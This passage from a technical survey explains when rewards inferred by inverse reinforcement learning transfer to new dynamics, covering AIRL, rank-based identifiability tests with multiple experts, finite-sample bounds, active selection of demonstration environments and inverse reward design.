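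## What makes an inferred reward carry over to new dynamics?

Several rewards can explain an expert's behaviour in one environment, but some of them fail under different dynamics. An algorithm can rule those out by considering fewer kinds of reward, or by using behaviour from more than one set of dynamics.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

In the two buildings, the inferred reward failed because it subtracted 9 for going right in the corridor, whatever lay to the right. An algorithm that can only return rewards of the form R(s) can't infer such a reward, because going left and going right both start in the corridor and must get the same reward.

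Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) build a method on this restriction in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call an inferred reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition function in some set. This is environment-independent equivalence, judged by optimal policies. Their experts maximise causal entropy, so each reward has exactly one optimal policy.

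Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy against a classifier that tries to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Training alternates between improving the classifier on new runs of the policy and updating the policy to make its runs harder to distinguish from the expert's. After training, f(s, a, s') should match the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking a in s. That probability depends on the value of the states a leads to, and hence on the dynamics. The function h captures this dependence as potential shaping, which leaves g as the reward. To use the reward in a new environment, we discard h and train a new policy on g.

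Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The corridor isn't linked to any other state, because no state leads to it. If we raise its reward from 0 to 20, every run in either building gains 20 on its first step, so the expert behaves as before. But suppose in a third building, going right leaves the robot in the corridor, while going left still leads to the goal. With a corridor reward of 20, staying in the corridor is worth 200 and going to the goal is worth 29, so the robot never leaves.

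Fu and colleagues state a similar theorem for dynamics that involve chance (Theorem 5.1), but linked states are not enough to guarantee its result. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example, the states are linked, the expert's actions don't affect the next state, and the true reward and its opposite both explain the expert's behaviour. The proof assumes that all states that can follow s must have the same potential, but when chance is involved, only the average potential after each action has to be the same.

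In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a stricter test, which they credit to Cao and colleagues (2021). Each action has a matrix of transition probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The test subtracts every other action's matrix from the first action's and stacks the differences into one matrix. One expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank |S| − 1, meaning |S| − 1 linearly independent rows. In the two-state example, both actions have the same matrix, so the difference has rank 0 instead of the required 1.

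Fu and colleagues also claim that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend only on the state (Theorem 5.2). Potential shaping is a counterexample when the shaping term depends on the next state. The claim does hold among rewards R(s, a) when the true reward depends only on the state. This is because, if all actions had the same effects, the expert would choose at random under the true reward but not under a reward that favoured one action.

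### How well state-only rewards transfer in practice

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward. A version that allowed rewards R(s, a) recovered a shaped reward, and after the transition probabilities were changed, the policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than random actions.

They then moved a wall in a maze to block the route used in training. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently led the agent to the goal. In a harder test, they inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Trained on the state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs. Its average score was 130.3, compared with −58.8 for a policy copied directly from the undamaged ant and 315.5 for one trained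 on the true reward. The inferred reward therefore transferred, but performance was considerably worse than with the true reward.

The restriction can also lower performance when the agent only has to imitate the expert in the original environment. In that setting, state-only AIRL scored 891.9 on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, while the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8. On a swimming robot, the two versions scored almost the same.

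Some tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the state. Suppose Alice wants the robot to be quiet in the yard. R(s) gives fast and quiet mode the same reward there, and the robot stays in the yard in either mode, so R(s) can't favour quiet mode. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) therefore allows the reward to depend on actions. Its classifier uses a compressed description of states and actions, trained to contain as little information about the dynamics as possible. In four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, the method produced rewards closer to the true one and higher returns than earlier adversarial methods. However, when two rewards produce identical behaviour in training, the choice between them depends only on the method's built-in biases.

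### Do random environments meet the conditions?

Several later studies found that AIRL transferred poorly, and some blamed its assumptions about the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues argue that these assumptions are rarely the problem in large environments. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert follows its own policy, and let I be the identity matrix. They claim that AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if

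rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

with a discount factor close to 1.

They then treat P as random, with every possible set of next-state probabilities equally likely. When there are many states, P − I has one singular value equal to 0, and the others are close to 1. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches different directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The condition therefore holds with high probability, even if there are small errors in P. They get similar results when part of the environment is known, such as the locations of some obstacles.

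The condition is too weak, though. It only means the expert eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting, which always happens if every transition has positive probability. The two-state example meets it, since P − I has rank 1 there, but the expert's behaviour is still equally consistent with the true reward and its opposite. Averaging over the expert's actions removes the comparisons between actions, which are the only evidence about the reward.

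The optimistic conclusion still holds for random environments under the stricter test. If we draw the transition probabilities for each action independently, the difference between two actions' transition matrices has rank |S| − 1 with probability 1. But in such an environment a robot can jump from any state to any other, whereas real robots can reach only a few states in one step and can't influence some parts of the state at all.

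Zhang and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Theorem 52, under which any change in the dynamics can make an inferred reward fail, mostly because they assume that the reward depends only on the state. The theorem relies on rewards that vary with the next state, which this assumption rules out. Their result therefore doesn't help if the true reward depends on actions or next states.

They attribute AIRL's poor results to the reinforcement-learning algorithms used inside it, not to the framework itself. They recommend inferring the reward with an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's runs, then training in the new environment with one that reuses old runs. They report that this combination significantly improves transfer.

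### Experts under different dynamics

If the reward can depend on actions, one expert is not enough. Rolland and colleagues start from a formula by Cao and colleagues for an expert who maximises causal entropy. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then makes the expert's policy optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) v(s'), summing over s',

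where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus. An algorithm that knows the policy exactly is still free to choose |S| numbers. A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics gives a second formula, with its own |S| free numbers, and the two formulas must produce the same R.

Suppose a robot moves between rooms A and B using two buttons, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In the first environment, button 1 keeps it in its room and button 2 sends it to the other room. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. Apart from a constant, the only reward changes that the first expert can't reveal come from a potential of t in room A and −t in room B. For the second expert, they come from a potential of u in A and −u in B.

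| Room and button | Change hidden from the first expert | Change hidden from the second expert |
|---|---|---|
| A, button 1 | 0.1t | 1.9u |
| A, button 2 | 1.9t | 0.1u |
| B, button 1 | −0.1t | −1.9u |
| B, button 2 | −1.9t | −0.1u |

A change to the reward leaves both experts' policies the same only if the two columns agree, which requires t = u = 0. The two policies together therefore determine the reward up to a constant.

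Rolland and colleagues turn this comparison into a test (Theorem 3). For each action a, they place I − γ₁T¹_a beside I − γ₂T²_a, where the superscripts refer to the two experts, and they stack the results for all actions. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the whole matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In the example, the matrix is

| Room and button | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
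| A, button 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| A, button 2 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, button 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| B, button 2 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

and its rank is 3, as required. The experts could also share the same dynamics and have different discount factors. The condition is then the same as the test for state-only rewards, and the rooms pass that too.

The corridor buildings fail the rank condition because their matrix has rank 4, not the required 5. Experts in the two buildings don't reveal the overall level of reward in the corridor. This may not matter when the reward is used in a third environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits both experts has the right optimal policy there if and only if an expert there would reveal nothing new (Theorem 11). Not knowing the corridor's level is harmless in any building where the robot always leaves the corridor after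 one step, but not in the one where it can stay.

If part of the state changes independently of the actions and the rest of the state, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward (Corollary 6). For example, a robot's reward might include a bonus for sunny weather. The robot can't affect the weather, so the bonus never affects its choices. An algorithm that infers the wrong bonus therefore does no harm until the robot is moved to an environment where its actions can change the weather.

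In simulations by Rolland and colleagues, all 100 random environments passed the test with two experts, as did a grid of 100 cells with two different noise levels. The reward remained ambiguous in a windy grid, where the wind is independent of the robot. But after four experts had acted under different wind distributions, a fifth added no information about the reward, and the inferred reward gave optimal policies under other wind distributions.

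They also considered a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates on its own. Two experts facing different levels of volatility gave a matrix of rank 552, far below the required 799. The reward nevertheless transferred to a firm with 15 times the volatility of the more volatile expert. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they recovered the weights exactly.

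These results assume that R(s, a) stays the same when the dynamics change. The outcome reward in the shelf example breaks this assumption because the average reward for searching depends on how often the shelf is stocked. We could fix this by recording the outcome in the state and giving the reward for a step that starts with the part in hand. Otherwise, the reward depends on the next state and is ambiguous again. For example, if searching had three possible outcomes, two experts would give us at most two averages, which can't determine three separate rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that analyses of R(s, a) miss this ambiguity.

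### Learning from demonstrations

Rolland and colleagues assume that the algorithm knows each expert's exact policy. In practice it sees only a finite number of demonstrations, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing the rank test guarantees little in that case.

They add a second expert to their two-state example. In this expert's environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.25, or 0.25 + β after taking action 0 in state 0. The rank test passes for every β above 0. But if β = 0.01, the second expert takes action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.498 under the true reward and 0.502 under the opposite reward. Telling these apart reliably would take roughly 200,000 observed choices in that state. An algorithm with less data could easily return the opposite reward, which does badly once the robot can choose whether to stay in state 1.

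A useful measure must therefore quantify how different the dynamics are. For each transition function, the reward changes that the expert's behaviour can't reveal form a subspace. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the principal angles between two such subspaces, which generalise the angle between two lines. The smallest angle is always 0, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second smallest angle is above 0 exactly when the rank test passes, and a larger angle means that the test passes by a wider margin. With γ = 0.9, this angle is about 84 degrees for the two rooms and about 0.4 degrees for the two-state example with β = 0.01.

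Suppose an algorithm finds a reward under which both experts are within ε̂ of optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove (Theorem 3.10) that under any transition dynamics, a policy trained on this reward is within

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

of optimal for the true reward, where θ₂ is the second angle, and η and σ depend on the form of the entropy bonus and on the environment. If η and σ were the same in both examples, the bound for the two-state example would be more than 40,000 times weaker than the bound for the rooms.

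The constants in the bound can be very large. For the usual entropy bonus, they include the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2RH/τ), where H = 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward and τ is the weight of the bonus. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, these two factors alone multiply to about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their result is a worst-case guarantee, not a necessary condition, and that another form of entropy bonus avoids the exponential growth in H. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining which pairs of environments are informative than for estimating how many demonstrations to collect.

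They also give a guarantee for a single expert (Theorem 3.11), which requires a limit on the size of the rewards. The possible loss grows with the square of the sine of the largest angle between the old and new dynamics, and small changes in the dynamics produce small angles. After a small change, the robot may choose the wrong action, as in the shelf example with bounded rewards, but it can't lose much.

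Their experiments used a grid with two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. They tested the inferred reward in a south wind, and in still air with the effects of the actions shifted round. Stronger training winds made the two experts' dynamics differ more, and the reward transferred better, as the theorem predicts. Transfer also improved with more demonstrations.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

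A laboratory can often easily change an object's friction or mass, but every demonstration needs a skilled operator. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the algorithm choose the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration from a finite set. The algorithm is given the features the reward depends on, but not their weights.

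Some dynamics reveal more than others. Villin and colleagues measure how much the expert's optimal behaviour would change if the weights changed slightly in a given direction. If it would change a lot, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward in that direction. If it wouldn't change at all, no number of demonstrations will help. The measurement depends on the true weights, so the method has two phases:

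1. In the warm-up, the expert demonstrates under each of the available dynamics in turn, until the estimate of the weights is reliable.
2. In the active phase, the algorithm uses its current estimate to find the dynamics that would reveal most about the directions it knows least about. It requests a demonstration there, updates the estimate and repeats.

The rule in the active phase also targets the dynamics where the inferred reward could transfer worst. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss under any available dynamics is at most the information still to be gained there, multiplied by a factor that is the same for all of them. This upper bound is therefore highest where the most information remains to be gained.

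Their main guarantee (Theorem 3.6) is that, with high probability, the largest loss across the available dynamics falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. It requires a warm-up of at most half the rounds and a limit on the number of demonstrations per round. The rate depends on how many independent directions of the reward the available dynamics can reveal, not on how many dynamics there are. If only one of 100 environments is informative, an expert who takes them in turn gives 99 per cent of the demonstrations in uninformative ones. For dynamics outside the set, the bound has an extra term for directions that none of the available dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations can't reduce it (Theorem 3.7). For example, an algorithm that has only the two corridor buildings to choose from will never learn the corridor's reward.

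In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the algorithms 100 demonstrations and ten random transition functions, some much more alike than others. They then tested the inferred rewards on 1,000 new transition functions.

| Where the expert demonstrated | Largest loss on new dynamics (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 13.63 |
| Each of the ten in turn | 19.59 |
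| One of the ten, chosen at random | 24.36 |

When the ten environments were about equally different from one another, actively choosing among them did only slightly better than taking them in turn (2.86 against 3.15), while using a single environment did much worse (18.18).

The biggest saving came on a set of 100 random mazes, where active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what 100 achieved when the expert took the mazes in turn. The theorem doesn't cover this version, because its proof needs the warm-up. The two-phase method, which includes the warm-up, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The required length of the warm-up depends on the true reward, so nobody can calculate it in advance, and Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget.

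The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze if it is open, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good. A person choosing demonstrations would probably have skipped these mazes.

### Treating a hand-written reward as evidence

A reward written by hand can have a similar problem. It may produce the right behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind but assign arbitrary values to anything outside it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the objective itself.

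Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they are designing for. The probability of a particular written reward is proportional to

exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment),

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Given a prior distribution over true rewards, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true reward.

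Suppose a designer writes a reward for a road without a ditch, giving 1 for reaching the far side and 0 for everything else. The true reward for entering a ditch makes no difference to how well the written reward works on that road, so the robot's beliefs about ditches stay as they were in the prior. Say the prior gives equal probability to rewards of −10, 0 and 10 for entering a ditch. On a new road, the route through a ditch is worth 1 under the written reward and the longer way round is worth 0.9, so a robot that takes the written reward literally goes through the ditch.

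Uncertainty alone doesn't change this, because the average of −10, 0 and 10 is also 0. The robot must also be cautious. If it judges each route by the worst plausible reward, the route through the ditch is worth 1 − 10 = −9, and the robot goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use such cautious planning, and in small simulated grids their robot avoided lava that the designer had not anticipated. However, caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless or useful, and it doesn't guarantee an optimal policy in the new environment.

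Later work gathers more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan ask the designer for a separate reward for each of several environments. Each reward only has to work in its own environment. An algorithm then looks for one common reward that explains them all and works in every environment. In user studies with grids and a robot arm, this was faster and easier than writing a single reward for all the environments, and it gave better solutions.

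*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) asks the designer to choose between candidate rewards and selects each question to be as informative as possible. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) selects environments instead, much as Villin and colleagues do. It looks for environments where the current reward is likely to fail and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly.

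### Which changes does each remedy cover?

| Remedy | What it requires | Changes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| State-only reward | A true reward that depends only on the state, and actions whose effects differ enough to reveal it | Any dynamics |
| One expert, with bounded rewards R(s, a) | Near-optimal behaviour under the inferred reward | Small changes, with a loss that grows with the change |
| Several experts | The same R(s, a) for all of them, under sufficiently different dynamics | Any dynamics, or a particular new environment under a weaker condition |
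| Chosen dynamics | Known features and an environment that is cheap to alter | The available dynamics, and others as far as the available ones reveal what matters there |
| Inverse reward design | A written reward that works in its own environment, and a prior over true rewards | New kinds of outcome, through caution and without a guarantee of optimality |

"Any dynamics" in the table means any transition probabilities over the same states and actions. If the states change too, features help for the same reason that labels helped with abstract specifications. The weights on sales, capital and investment apply to any firm that reports those three quantities, even if its possible capital levels differ. But if the true reward also depends on something the features omit, such as pollution, observing experts in more environments can't recover that part of the reward.
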